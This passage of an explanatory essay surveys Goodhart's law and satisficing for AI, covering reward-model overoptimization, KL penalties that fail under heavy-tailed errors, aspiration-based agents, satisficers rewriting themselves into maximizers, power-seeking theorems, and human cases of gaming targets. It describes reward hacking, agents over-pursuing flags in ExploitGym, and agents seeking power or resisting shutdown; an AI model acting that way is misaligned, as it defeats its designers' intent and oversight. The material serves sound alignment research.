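|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1% | 1.08 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 10% | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 63% | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | over 99.9% | 0.00 |

At best-of-10, the flaw hardly matters, and a designer who tested the system at that level might never see it. At best-of-1,000, an exploit is usually selected, and the average result is worse than with 10 draws. The best number of draws here is somewhat above 100. If exploits were ten times rarer, the designer could use many more draws.

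### Light and heavy tails

The table contrasts two extreme cases of a more general pattern, which depends on how quickly very large errors become rare. Statisticians describe this by saying how light or heavy the tail of the distribution is. Heights have a light tail, so if two people have a combined height of four metres, both are probably tall. Fortunes have a heavy tail, so if two people have a combined fortune of a billion dollars, one of them probably has almost all of it. Formally, a tail is heavy if the chance of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than every exponential e^(−tx) with t above zero.

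*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats a proxy score as the sum of true value and error, and examines how the average true value of answers scoring above a threshold changes as the threshold rises. If the errors are independent of true value and have a sufficiently light tail, and true value has no upper limit, this average rises without limit. If the errors have a heavy tail and true value a much lighter one, it falls back to the average for all answers, because extreme scores then come from extreme errors and are almost unrelated to quality. The same calculation applies to a satisficer that picks at random among answers above its threshold, so a satisficer with a high enough threshold can fail in the same way as a maximizer.

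El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, independently found that the effect of further optimization depends on the tail of the error distribution. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. For heavy-tailed errors, they give a rough limit on selection: if the proxy and the goal have a correlation of ρ, keeping a smaller share of the options than √(1/ρ² − 1) may be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.9, that means keeping roughly the top half. Safely keeping only the top 1 percent would require a correlation of 0.99995. This limit is severe, since most designers would be very pleased with a correlation of 0.9, but it does not apply when the errors are normally distributed.

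### What tails mean for KL penalties

Tails also affect one of the most common safeguards in AI training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), engineers train a language model to produce answers that a reward model scores highly. They usually add a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The penalty grows as the language model's output distribution moves away from that of the original model, which should keep its answers close to the kinds that the reward model can score reliably.

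Kwa and colleagues prove that limiting KL divergence from the starting model fails to prevent overoptimization when errors in the score have a heavy tail. Some policies then have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence, while their true value is practically no better than the starting model's.

Suppose, for example, that the chance of an ordinary answer scoring above t is 1/t³. A policy could behave normally except for one answer in 1,000, which it draws from those scoring above 10,000. This adds at least 10 to the average score, while the policy's KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.02. If the policy instead draws one answer in 100,000 from those scoring above 1,000,000, it still adds at least 10, and the divergence falls to about 0.0003. With a light tail, where the chance of exceeding t is e^(−t), each of these policies would have a divergence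 of about 10, because the starting model would give such high-scoring answers so rarely that producing them even occasionally would be a large departure from it.

Such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think a fixed cap on KL divergence could still push a policy in this direction, because making its rare exploits more extreme raises the score while barely increasing the divergence. A reward with an upper limit would remove the heavy tail, but this is a drawback where the real stakes are heavy-tailed. For example, a trading agent with a clipped reward has no incentive to avoid enormous losses.

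Best-of-n is less vulnerable to this trick because it can't make any answer more than n times as likely as it was originally. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, the winning score grows only as a power of the logarithm of n. Best-of-n therefore avoids the most severe form of this failure, although it can still pick an answer that exploits the reward.

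Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The smaller model's scores for random strings of text looked light-tailed, as did the larger model's scores for text written by a language model. The larger model's scores for random strings were harder to classify. They then searched for strings with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring string 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain less than 0.03 in average reward, whereas the exploit in the theorem gains a lot of reward with very little KL divergence. However, they could search only a tiny fraction of possible texts, and future rewards may have heavier tails.

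### When bad answers get noisier scores

Experimenters keep finding overoptimization, as *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* did, which is puzzling if reward models have light tails. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on true value. In their example, true value is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy scores answers correctly if their true value is more than 1 above or below the average, and adds a normal error with a standard deviation of 2 to the rest. The error averages zero at every level of quality and has a light tail. But an answer that scores 8 is almost certainly a mediocre one with a lucky error, because an answer truly worth 8 is far rarer than an error that large. Harder selection can therefore lower true value. Answers scoring above 1 have an average true value of about 0.7, but those scoring above 4 average only about 0.3. The average never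 exceeds 1, however high the threshold.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, apply this idea to questions with right and wrong answers. Suppose the scores of both groups are normal. Right answers have the higher mean, μ_c against μ_w, but the scores of wrong answers are more spread out, with standard deviation σ_w against σ_c. Best-of-n improves at first because right answers score higher on average. With enough draws, the best-scoring wrong answer overtakes the best-scoring right one, at roughly

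n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)].

If the means are 1 apart and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.25, the crossover is at about 3,000 draws. Raising the second standard deviation, which measures the spread of the proxy's scores for bad answers, to 1.4 lowers the crossover to about 23 draws. A modest change in that spread can therefore determine whether a designer needs slack.

### Checking the highest scores

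Designers rarely know how a proxy's errors are distributed, but they can check which answers it ranks highest. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) propose collecting many answers to the same prompts, ranking them by proxy score, and plotting their average true value against their rank. Best-of-n can get worse with more draws only if this curve falls somewhere as proxy score rises, and for large n only the highest-scoring end of the curve matters. At n = 64, about half of the selected answers come from the top 1 percent of scores, so a proxy that is accurate overall can still fail in use.

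In one experiment by Gui and colleagues, a reward model scored answers to mathematics problems without access to the questions. Accuracy peaked at best-of-4 and had fallen by about six percentage points at best-of-256. When the same model was given the questions, accuracy peaked at best-of-64 and there was no statistically clear decline. Gui and colleagues also examined 65 combinations of a task and a reward model in public data. Failures at the top were rare, and all of them were in code generation. Applying heavy slack to every task would have sacrificed value in most of these combinations.

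They use half of the data to choose a limit on n and the other half to test whether it helps. The check predicted where a limit would help about as well as ordinary ranking accuracy did, so its main advantage is that it also suggests what the limit should be. It gives no assurance about selecting from more answers than were sampled for each prompt. With 32 answers per prompt, an exploit that occurs once in 1,000 answers would appear for only about 3 percent of prompts.

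The check also requires someone to determine how good the answers really are. Yano and colleagues avoid this by fitting two bell curves to the scores, assuming that the higher-scoring one represents right answers, and estimating the crossover from their shapes. This saves labour but relies on the proxy being right on average, which may be what is in doubt.

If the highest scores are unreliable, favoring the top scorers less strongly may help. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (2026) tested this with models that turn images and instructions into robot actions. The benefit was modest, and no single setting was best for both performance measures under every type of error. Favoring top scorers too strongly led to choices based on overestimated scores, while favoring them too weakly left useful information unused.

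### A rule for using slack

Slack helps when extreme scores are mostly error, as with rare exploits, or when the last gains in the score come from sacrificing things the proxy doesn't measure. It wastes value when extreme scores mostly reflect real quality. In the example with normal errors, stopping at best-of-10 gives up more than half the gain from best-of-1,000.

Slack cannot repair a proxy whose higher scores predict lower true value from the start. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives a formula that helps to identify such proxies when true value and error are both normal. If a is the variance of true value, b is the variance of the error and c is their covariance, each extra point of proxy score predicts (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) points of true value. With independent errors of equal size, this is one half, as in the best-of-n example. But if a is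 1, b is 4 and c is −1.5, the proxy's errors are large and tend to favour bad answers, and each extra point of score predicts a quarter of a point less true value. Weaker selection reduces the harm, but choosing at random would give better results than any selection for high scores.

Optimizing a proxy can also produce the wrong behaviour even when the proxy is nearly right. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that receives a small reward for reaching a stepping stone on the way to its real goal. If the goal is hard enough to reach, the agent gets more reward by staying on the stepping stone forever. Asking it for half as much reward would not help, because it could still get that much by staying there.

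## Replacing a maximum with a target

The most direct way to build slack into an objective is to ask for a certain amount of something instead of as much as possible. For example, a tidying robot could aim to leave no more than five toys on the floor, rather than as few as it can. Extreme results then earn no extra reward. But the designer still has to decide how the agent chooses among the many plans that reach the target, and how much effort it should spend on making sure the target is met.

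### Three kinds of target

The simplest agent stops at the first acceptable plan, as Simon's house seller does with offers. Its behaviour depends on the order in which it considers plans. If it considers the gap under the sofa before the toy box, it puts the toys under the sofa.

Another agent looks for the plan most likely to reach the target of five toys or fewer on the floor. Any number within the target is equally good, but the agent still benefits from making success more certain. A robot that has cleared the floor can raise its chance of success by checking again or by locking the children out of the room.

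An agent can also aim to keep an expected total within a range. The expected total is the average of all possible totals, weighted by how likely each one is. If the robot has to leave an average of three to five toys on the floor, clearing the whole floor is as much a failure as leaving ten, so the robot has no incentive to overshoot.

### What the target x = 3.5 permits

In the earlier two-feature example, the true value is x + y, the proxy is x alone, and the resource constraint is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. Maximizing x moves the world from (3, 3) to about (4.25, 0).

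Suppose the designer asks for exactly x = 3.5 instead. This uses about 11.3 of the 20 units of resources, so y can be anything from 0 to about 3.12, and true value anything from 3.5 to about 6.62. The top of this range is almost as good as the best possible state, but the bottom is worse than the maximizer's result. The tie-breaker determines where in the range the machine ends up.

| Tie-breaker | y | True value |
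|---|---|---|
| Use all the remaining resources on y | 3.12 | 6.62 |
| Change y as little as possible | 3 | 6.5 |
| Choose y at random | 1.56 on average | 5.06 on average |
| Use as few resources as possible | 0 | 3.5 |

The frugal rule sounds the most modest but gives the worst result, because it treats y as a waste of resources. A random choice leaves the world better off than it started only about 20 percent of the time. Changing y as little as possible does well, but only a designer who knew that y mattered could have written that rule.

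The level of the target also matters. At x = 4, the highest possible total is 6, so any target above 4 leaves the world worse off than before, whichever tie-breaker is used. If the designer asks for "at least 3.5", the maximizer's choice of x ≈ 4.25 still meets the target.

### Painting one car pink

Mild optimization means pursuing a goal without searching for extreme ways to achieve it. *Mild optimization*, an entry on the AI alignment website Arbital, gives the example of an advanced AI that has to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer paints the car and stops.

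A designer might try to get this behaviour with a utility function that equals 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. Additional pink cars add no utility. But no plan is certain to work, and the AI ranks a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success above one with a 0.999 chance. It might repaint the car, post a guard, and then paint other cars in case something happens to the first. If more energy always raises the chance slightly, the AI will use all the energy it can get. Many of the ExploitGym agents did something similar on a small scale when they kept working after they had their flags, to make sure the scorer would accept them.

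One remedy is to penalize the AI for effort. If each hour of work reduced its utility by 0.001, the AI would stop once another hour added less than 0.1 percentage points to its chance of success. However, this makes measured effort a second proxy, which the AI could lower by getting someone else to do the work.

Another remedy is satisficing, in which the AI accepts any plan with at least a 0.95 chance of success. Arbital describes this as an improvement because the AI can now choose a mild plan. But the AI does not have to choose one, because a plan with a 0.99999999 chance of success also passes, however extreme it is.

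Mild optimization also differs from low impact, the aim of having an AI change as little as possible apart from its task. An AI trying to eliminate every trace of its impact may search through bizarre plans, and that search is likely to find any flaw in the impact measure. In the two-feature example, an impact measure that left out y would not have protected y. Arbital recommends combining a small, achievable goal with a penalty on impact, and pursuing both mildly.

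### Aiming for an exact average

SatisfIA, a project that Jobst Heitzig leads at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, develops agents that aim for a specified expected total. Heitzig (2024), in *[Aspiration-based designs] 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm*, describes the simplest version. The agent tracks some quantity, such as a household's stock of apples, without assuming that more is better. Its goal, which Heitzig calls an aspiration, is to make the expected total equal a given number.

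An agent that only has to hit a target on average can still act in extreme ways. It could toss a weighted coin at the start, then either maximize or minimize the quantity. An AI told to restore the Earth's average temperature to its pre-industrial level might choose at random between causing an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect, with the odds set so that the expected temperature is exactly right.

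Heitzig's algorithm looks for less extreme actions. Before it starts, the agent works out the lowest and highest expected totals that it could reach from each situation and after each action. It then repeats four steps:

1. Give each action its own aspiration. This is the current aspiration if the action can achieve it, and otherwise the nearest value that the action can achieve.
2. Pick two actions, one whose aspiration is no higher than the current one and one whose aspiration is no lower.
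3. Choose between them at random, with odds that make their average equal the current aspiration.
4. Carry out the action, see what happens, and set a new aspiration at the same relative position in the range that is now possible.

Suppose a household robot can walk to the market, take a bus, or stay at home. Walking always gets it there, but the bus arrives before closing only two times in three. At the market, it can buy 3 apples or 6. It can therefore average 3 to 6 apples by walking, 2 to 4 by taking the bus, and 0 by staying at home.

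Suppose the aspiration is an average of 2.5 apples and the robot considers walking and staying at home. Neither action can average 2.5. The nearest averages are 3 for walking and 0 for staying at home, so the robot reaches 2.5 by walking and buying three apples with probability 5/6, and otherwise staying at home.

If the robot considers the bus instead, it takes the bus for certain, because 2.5 is within that range, a quarter of the way from 2 to 4. If the bus arrives on time, the new aspiration is the same fraction of the way from 3 to 6, or 3.75. The robot then buys six apples with probability 1/4 and three with probability 3/4. Since it reaches the market two times in three, it averages ⅔ × 3.75 = 2.5 apples overall.

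With an aspiration of 3.5, both walking and the bus can achieve the right average, so the robot may choose either. The results can be quite different:

| Aspiration | How the robot travels | No apples | Three apples | Six apples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | Walks or stays at home | 1/6 | 5/6 | 0 |
| 2.5 | Takes the bus | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| 3.5 | Walks | 0 | 5/6 | 1/6 |
| 3.5 | Takes the bus | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |

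Heitzig proves that the algorithm achieves the right average whenever the agent's model of the world predicts the probabilities correctly, the aspiration is achievable, and the task has a finite number of situations, none of which can occur twice. The proof works backwards from the end of the task. Step 3 chooses the odds that give the right average, and step 4 preserves it because every possible next situation gets an aspiration at the same relative position.

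The guarantee covers only the average, and no shopping trip in the table produces 2.5 or 3.5 apples. This limit hardly matters for a household that shops every week, because the surpluses and shortages tend to cancel out, but it matters a great deal for a task the agent does only once, such as changing the climate. The guarantee also covers only the quantity the agent measures, so a robot that stole its apples could satisfy it.

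### Several quantities and a choice of safe actions

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) extends the method to several quantities at once. The aspiration becomes a set of acceptable combinations of averages. For example, a designer who wants ten pieces of fruit at no more than one euro each specifies that apples plus oranges must equal 10 and the cost must be at most 10 euros. The agent never combines fruit and money into a single score, so it can't make up for an excessive price by buying more apples. The set must be convex, meaning that any mixture of two acceptable combinations is also acceptable.

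The quantities can also be the probabilities of events. A designer could require a delivery robot to have at least a 95 percent chance of delivering the parcel and at most a 1 percent chance of damaging it. The robot would then be free to choose any route that meets both conditions.

The full set of achievable averages can have a complicated shape, so the algorithm works within a simpler one. With two quantities, this is a triangle whose corners are the average results of three reference policies, and in general d quantities require d + 1 policies. At each step, the agent picks one action by whatever criterion the designer has supplied. It then finds other actions that would bring the averages back if the first one moved them away from the aspiration. Finally, it calculates a random mixture of these actions that meets the aspiration while making the first action as likely as possible.

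The aspiration set usually shrinks as the agent acts. Keeping the set large preserves more options for later, but shrinking it gives the agent more freedom in its next action. Dima and colleagues suggest shrinking it evenly, so an agent with ten steps would remove a tenth of the set's original volume at each step and finish with a single point. Shrinking can also stop a satisficer from maximizing in more situations, because even if its original goal was "at least this much", its later aspirations may have an upper limit below the maximum.

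The agent can use safety criteria to select the action it is free to choose. One criterion is how far the agent's behaviour departs from a default policy, such as one learned from people doing similar tasks. Another is "disordering potential", which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it malfunctioned or tried to cause chaos. If each action has only one possible result, this equals the natural logarithm of the number of courses of events the agent could bring about. A situation with one possible future scores 0, and one with 100 possible futures scores about 4.6.

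Dima and colleagues warn against simply minimizing these scores, because they are proxies too. They suggest choosing actions at random but favouring those with better scores. Criteria based only on the next step can also backfire. Suppose an agent must bring home 14 apples in a week and can pick or eat up to six a day. If it tries to keep the number still needed in the middle of what remains possible, it picks six on each of the first two days. If it tries to avoid large daily changes, it does nothing for four days and then has to pick six on each of the last two.

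The method takes fairly little computation in a small, fully known environment. Preparation time grows in proportion to the number of possible combinations of situation, action and next situation. The work at each step grows in proportion to the number of actions and, for aspiration sets of the simplest shape, with the fourth power of the number of quantities. But a real task may have far too many situations to list. Dima and colleagues report that preliminary experiments with a single quantity suggest reinforcement learning could approximate the values the method needs.

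The researchers could not prove how long it takes to find suitable reference policies, so they measured it on randomly generated tasks with ten steps and about a million possible endings. They ran 1,000 simulations for each number of quantities, d, from one to eight. For each d, the average number of attempts was below 2d + 1, or 17 for eight quantities. In a separate example, an agent moving around a five-by-five grid for ten steps finished with an aspiration inside the original set. These experiments show that the method can be practical on small problems, but they do not test whether it reduces specification gaming when a measured quantity is a poor proxy.

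### Why a satisficer might build a maximizer

An agent that can rewrite its own code may not keep the decision rule its designers gave it. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argued that this is a serious weakness of satisficers. Write U for utility and E for its expected value. Then in general

E(U if a maximizer of U exists) ≥ E(U if a satisficer of U exists).

A maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes makes a worse one. So a satisficer with a plan that reaches its target could also reach it by turning itself into a maximizer, which could carry out the same plan or a better one. This may be easier when the plan is complicated and the satisficer's code is simple to rewrite. The argument assumes that nobody punishes the agent for being a maximizer.

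The inequality shows that rewriting is acceptable to the satisficer, but not that the satisficer will prefer it. Several commenters pointed out that an agent already on course to reach its target gains nothing from rewriting. Such an agent is indifferent, so its tie-breaking rule determines whether it rewrites.

In one commenter's example, however, rewriting is the only acceptable choice. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, is on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she can take 9 or refuse them and get 10. As a satisficer, she would take the 9, so her expected winnings before the toss are ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximizer, she would hold out for 10, which would raise her expected winnings to 9, so she rewrites herself as a maximizer.

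Sally has this problem because she judges each decision separately. If she could commit to a complete strategy before the toss, she would plan to refuse the 9 paperclips. Armstrong concluded from this that a satisficer choosing whole strategies would often behave like a maximizer. A commenter replied that it would still differ whenever several strategies reached the target, because the original tie-breaker could then choose among them. This reply is right, but it means that safety depends on how demanding the target is. Sally's target of 9 is the most that any strategy can achieve on average, so it leaves no slack.

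Other replies concern where to put the limit. Armstrong's satisficer accepts any plan that makes at least 9 paperclips on average. A plan with a 10^−100 chance of making 10^101 paperclips has an average of 10, so it qualifies even though it will almost certainly produce nothing. The designer could instead cap the utility of each outcome at 9 paperclips, which makes this gamble almost worthless. But an agent that maximizes the capped utility will keep taking steps to raise its chance of getting all 9, as in the pink-car example.

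A two-sided target gives better protection than a minimum alone. One commenter described an agent that is satisfied only if the expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11. This agent has a reason not to become a paperclip maximizer, because a maximizer would overshoot the range. The same applies to a robot that has to bring home 3.5 apples on average. But a two-sided target does not rule out a weighted coin toss between building a maximizer and building a minimizer, so the criteria for choosing among acceptable plans have to exclude that plan.

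Arbital calls the general problem a lack of reflective stability. A satisficer is willing to build another satisficer, but it may be just as willing to build a maximizer. Without rewriting itself, an agent that can write and run programs could hand its task to a program that optimizes hard, and that program might keep running after the task is finished. A rule that limited only the agent's own effort would not prevent this, because handing over the task would take very little effort. Arbital describes quantilizers, which choose at random from the best-scoring part of a base distribution, as a possible step towards a solution.

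### Seeking power without maximizing

Even a satisficer that never rewrites itself may share some of a maximizer's dangerous tendencies. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) studies agents that seek power, which roughly means moving into positions from which they can reach many different outcomes. Staying in operation usually counts as seeking power, because an agent that is switched off can no longer act.

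Their simplest example comes from the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can reach either a cherry or an apple. Suppose these three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, which gives six possible utility functions. A maximizer avoids the ghost under four of them.

A satisficer might choose at random among outcomes worth at least 3. Under two of the six utility functions, death is worth 0, so the satisficer always survives. Under the other four, death and one of the fruits both qualify, so it survives half the time. Its average chance of survival is 2/3, the same as the maximizer's.

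This happens because both rules depend only on the numbers. If every outcome is equally likely to receive each number, each rule picks every outcome equally often on average. Two of the three outcomes require survival, so both agents survive two-thirds of the time. If 999 outcomes out of 1,000 required survival, both would survive 99.9 percent of the time. Lowering the satisficer's standard does not change this average.

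Turner and Tadepalli prove a more general result. Let A be a set of outcomes that the agent can reach without power, and let B be a larger set that contains n copies of A. Any utility function's values can be rearranged among the outcomes in many ways. The rearrangements that make the agent more likely to choose from B outnumber those that make it more likely to choose from A by at least n to 1. The proof pairs each rearrangement that favours A with n different ones that favour B.

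The theorem covers any rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available options, provided that the copies fit the environment's symmetries. This includes agents that maximize utility, satisfice, minimize utility, or choose at random among plans with exactly the target expected total.

These agents are all retargetable, meaning that a change of goal can redirect them from one kind of outcome to another. A weak agent may not be retargetable. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an early learning algorithm called DQN explored too poorly to leave the first room, so no change to the rewards for collecting items could send it elsewhere. A later algorithm, Go-Explore, could explore much further. Turner and Tadepalli expect better algorithms to be more retargetable in general, so they think agents will tend more strongly to seek power as they improve.

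They also list cases where their results are not worrying or do not apply. An agent might seek power for purposes that people approve of, or its decisions might not be retargetable. It might also be retargetable only over its immediate actions, not over final outcomes. For example, an agent that chose each of Pac-Man's moves at random would probably soon run into a ghost.

### Does counting goals predict behaviour?

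In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) makes three objections to the earlier theorem by Turner and colleagues that the 2022 result builds on. The first is that seeking power in this technical sense falls far short of taking control away from humanity. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law, and so does not rob banks. An agent that wants to help people will also try to put itself in a good position to do so.

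Thorstad's next objection uses a thought experiment called Dreamland. Suppose the designers replace the single state of being switched off with a large network of harmless states, where the agent only counts sheep and can never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most rearrangements of the agent's goals favour going there. The supposed danger would then be easy to remove. But if a sophisticated agent would regard all the states in Dreamland as much the same, the number of states is a poor guide to its behaviour.

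The remaining objection is that an agent acts on the goals it has, not on rearrangements of them. The theorem might still matter if a small change in training could easily have produced one of the rearranged goals, but that is a claim about training, and the theorem does not prove it. Engineers who train a robot to clean rooms do not pick its goal at random from every possible way to assign values to states of the world.

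This last objection is the strongest, and it also applies to the 2022 theorem, which counts rearrangements in the same way. A designer cannot use the theorem to estimate how likely a particular satisficer is to resist being switched off. But the theorem undermines the argument that a satisficer will seek less power than a maximizer simply because it settles for less. Anyone who makes that argument has to explain what else about the satisficer's goals or decision rule produces the difference.

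Criteria that depend on more than expected utility, such as disordering potential, can produce such a difference because the theorem does not cover them. In the Pac-Man game, the path to the ghost leaves only one possible future and scores 0, while the path to the fruit leaves two and scores about 0.7. An agent that favoured low scores would therefore tend to choose the path to the ghost whenever both paths met its target. The same preference would make a household robot more likely to let its owner switch it off.

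## Targets out of reach and the pressure to cheat

A target removes the incentive for extreme results only if the agent can reach it. An agent that keeps falling short has as much reason to push on as a maximizer does, and once the honest methods have failed, many of the methods left to try are dishonest. This happened to many of the ExploitGym agents. People have the same problem, and researchers have studied it in the laboratory, public services and companies.

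### Nine words in a minute

Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004), in *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, had 154 undergraduates play seven rounds of a word game. In each round, the students had one minute to make as many English words as they could from a new set of seven letters. One group was told to do their best. Another had a goal of nine words per round, which only the top tenth of a pilot group had reached. A third group had the same goal and earned $2 each time they met it.

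The students then checked their own work with a Scrabble dictionary and reported the rounds in which they had made nine valid words. They believed nobody could compare these reports with their workbooks. But an extra round had used a different set of letters for each student, which let the experimenters match each report to its workbook without learning any names.

| Group | Rounds with nine valid words | Students who overstated at least once | False claims after making eight words |
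|---|---|---|---|
| Do your best | 12% | 10.5% | 15% |
| Goal without payment | 13% | 22.7% | 34% |
| Goal with payment | 24% | 30.2% | 48% |

The goal at least doubled the share of students who cheated. Honest output averaged 5.5, 5.8 and 6.2 valid words a round in the three groups, a difference that could be due to chance. Schweitzer and colleagues think the one-minute limit left little room for extra effort to raise output. The difference in cheating between the paid and unpaid goals could also be due to chance. The paid students held envelopes containing $14 and could have kept all of it, but only one took money for a round they had reported as a miss, and that student took $1.

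Most of the lies were small. Students with a goal who reported some misses honestly and lied about others averaged 7.5 valid words in the rounds they lied about and 5.0 in the rest. Schweitzer and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that a small lie is easier to justify and a near miss is harder to admit. A later anagram experiment also found more cheating close to the target. It compared three kinds of performance pay. All three produced about the same output, but pay tied to a target led to the most cheating.

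These results don't show that a lower target always reduces cheating. The 2004 experiment compared a hard goal with no goal, rather than with an easy one. The students made about six words in a typical round, so a goal of seven would have let many more succeed honestly, but it would also have left more of them one word short.

### Eight minutes for an ambulance

In 1996, the British government set a target for ambulance services in England to reach 75 percent of "category A" calls, those that may be immediately life-threatening, within eight minutes. For years, most services missed it and faced few consequences. From 2002, the government published an annual rating of each service, from zero to three stars. A service that reached fewer than 65 percent of these calls in time would get no stars, and its chief executive might lose their job.

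Bevan and Hood (2006) describe this system as "targets and terror" in *What's Measured Is What Matters*. Reported performance improved dramatically, but inspectors found that about a third of the services had "corrected" some of their response times. In accurate records, the number of responses declines fairly smoothly as response time increases, but some services' records had a spike at eight minutes and too few responses just after it.

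Saving a minute helps patients on either side of the eight-minute line. In a Scottish study of people whose hearts had stopped and whom an ambulance had reached within 14 minutes, 6 percent survived to leave hospital. The researchers estimated that arriving in eight minutes or five would have raised this to between 8 and 10 percent. Yet ambulance staff told inspectors that arriving in 8.01 minutes and saving the patient counted as a failure.

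Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, tried to separate real improvement from false. Three of 32 English services met the target in the year to March 2001, and 26 of 31 did four years later. According to the inspectors, even the most dramatic corrections could have raised a service's figure by at most 6 percent, while performance had improved by up to 20 percent since 1999. Most of the gain in speed was therefore probably real. This estimate does not cover every kind of gaming, because services also decided which calls belonged in category A, and the share they placed there ranged from under 10 percent of emergency calls to over 50 percent.

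Wales began with the same 75 percent target as England but had no star ratings. When the Welsh service missed the target, the government lowered it to 65 percent in 2004 and 60 percent in 2005, and the service missed those too. It performed worse than rural services in England despite spending more per person. The pressure that led some English services to falsify their records apparently also led them to buy vehicles, change shifts and answer calls faster. Bevan and Hamblin conclude that a measurement system that creates no incentive to game it would probably not affect performance either, so designers should build in checks against gaming from the start. Bevan's *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?* also defends the targets, arguing that they brought real improvements in care.

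The English checks were weak. Inspectors had identified the Wiltshire service as one of the worst offenders, but its control room went on to alter nearly 600 category A response times between April 2005 and July 2006.

One hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not count, and at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result. Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service* describes how call handlers often sent several vehicles to one emergency to be sure that one would arrive in eight minutes, then stood down one in four vehicles before arrival. Both organizations could reach their targets without falsifying anything, so lower targets would have reduced the pressure but still not counted the delayed follow-ups or the wasted vehicle trips. England redesigned its ambulance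 targets in 2017 around patients' clinical needs, but according to Nuffield Trust's *Ambulance response times* (2025), services have consistently missed the targets since early 2021.

### Misconduct by firms above and below their aspirations

When a firm misses a target, it searches for solutions, and that search can extend to illegal ones. Xu, Zhou and Du (2019), in *Deviant Versus Aspirational Risk Taking*, studied 2,224 companies listed on Chinese stock exchanges between 2007 and 2013. Firms rarely record their bribes, so the researchers used unusually high spending on entertainment as an indirect measure of bribery. The further a firm's performance fell below its aspiration level, the more it spent this way. Firms above their aspiration level invested more in research and development as they did better, but did not spend more on entertainment.

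This is what we would expect if missed targets cause cheating, but the measure is only a proxy for cheating. A firm with falling sales might take more customers to dinner for legitimate reasons.

*Why “Good” Firms do Bad Things* (2010) found that success could also lead to misconduct. Among large American manufacturers, performance above either the firm's own aspirations or outsiders' expectations made illegal activity more likely. The paper attributes this to a mixture of hubris and fear of losing what the firm has gained. To reconcile some of these findings, Gao, Yang and Zhang (2021) argue in *Too bad to fear, too good to dare?* that the relationship between performance and misconduct may be U-shaped above the aspiration level, with misconduct falling as a firm gets further above its target, then rising again among the most successful firms.

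The studies cover different countries and kinds of wrongdoing, so they may conflict less than they seem to. But they make it hard to claim that meeting a target removes the temptation to cheat. A firm that does well this year may face higher expectations next year. Soviet planners created this problem by basing each year's target on the previous year's output. Bevan and Hood cite a 1958 observation that a wise factory director would exceed the plan by 5 percent but never by 25.

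### A model of an agent that cannot be satisfied

In *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026) analyse risk-sensitive satisficing, a simple rule that reproduces the switch from settling to restless search. The name comes from studies of foraging, in which animals that expect enough food tend to prefer reliable sources, while those that expect to fall short tend to gamble on variable ones.

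The agent chooses repeatedly among several options, each of which pays either 1 or 0 with an unknown probability. It gives each option the value

ρ × (r − S),

where ρ is the share of past trials spent on that option, r is its average reward so far and S is the aspiration level. It then picks the option with the highest value. If an option beats the aspiration, a larger share of trials makes it more attractive, so the agent sticks with what it knows. If every option falls short, a larger share makes an option less attractive, so the agent turns to whatever it has tried least.

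Suppose the first option averages a reward of 0.7 over 80 percent of the trials, and the second averages 0.8 over the other 20 percent.

| Aspiration | Value of first option | Value of second option | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | First |
| 0.75 | 0.8 × (−0.05) = −0.04 | 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 | Second |
| 0.9 | 0.8 × (−0.2) = −0.16 | 0.2 × (−0.1) = −0.02 | Second |

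With a target of 0.6, the agent stays with the first option, although the second is better. With a target of 0.75, it switches to the second option and stays there. With a target of 0.9, it also switches, but each further trial makes the second option's value more negative. If the averages stay the same, the two values become equal when the second option has two-thirds of the trials. From then on, the agent keeps switching between the two and spends about a third of its trials on the worse one.

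Shinriki and colleagues show that the rule can be rewritten as a weighted average of what the agent has observed and its aspiration level. The smaller the share of its time the agent spends on an option, the closer its estimate for that option moves to the aspiration level, even though the agent has discarded no data. An agent with an unreachable aspiration therefore keeps returning to options it has already found disappointing.

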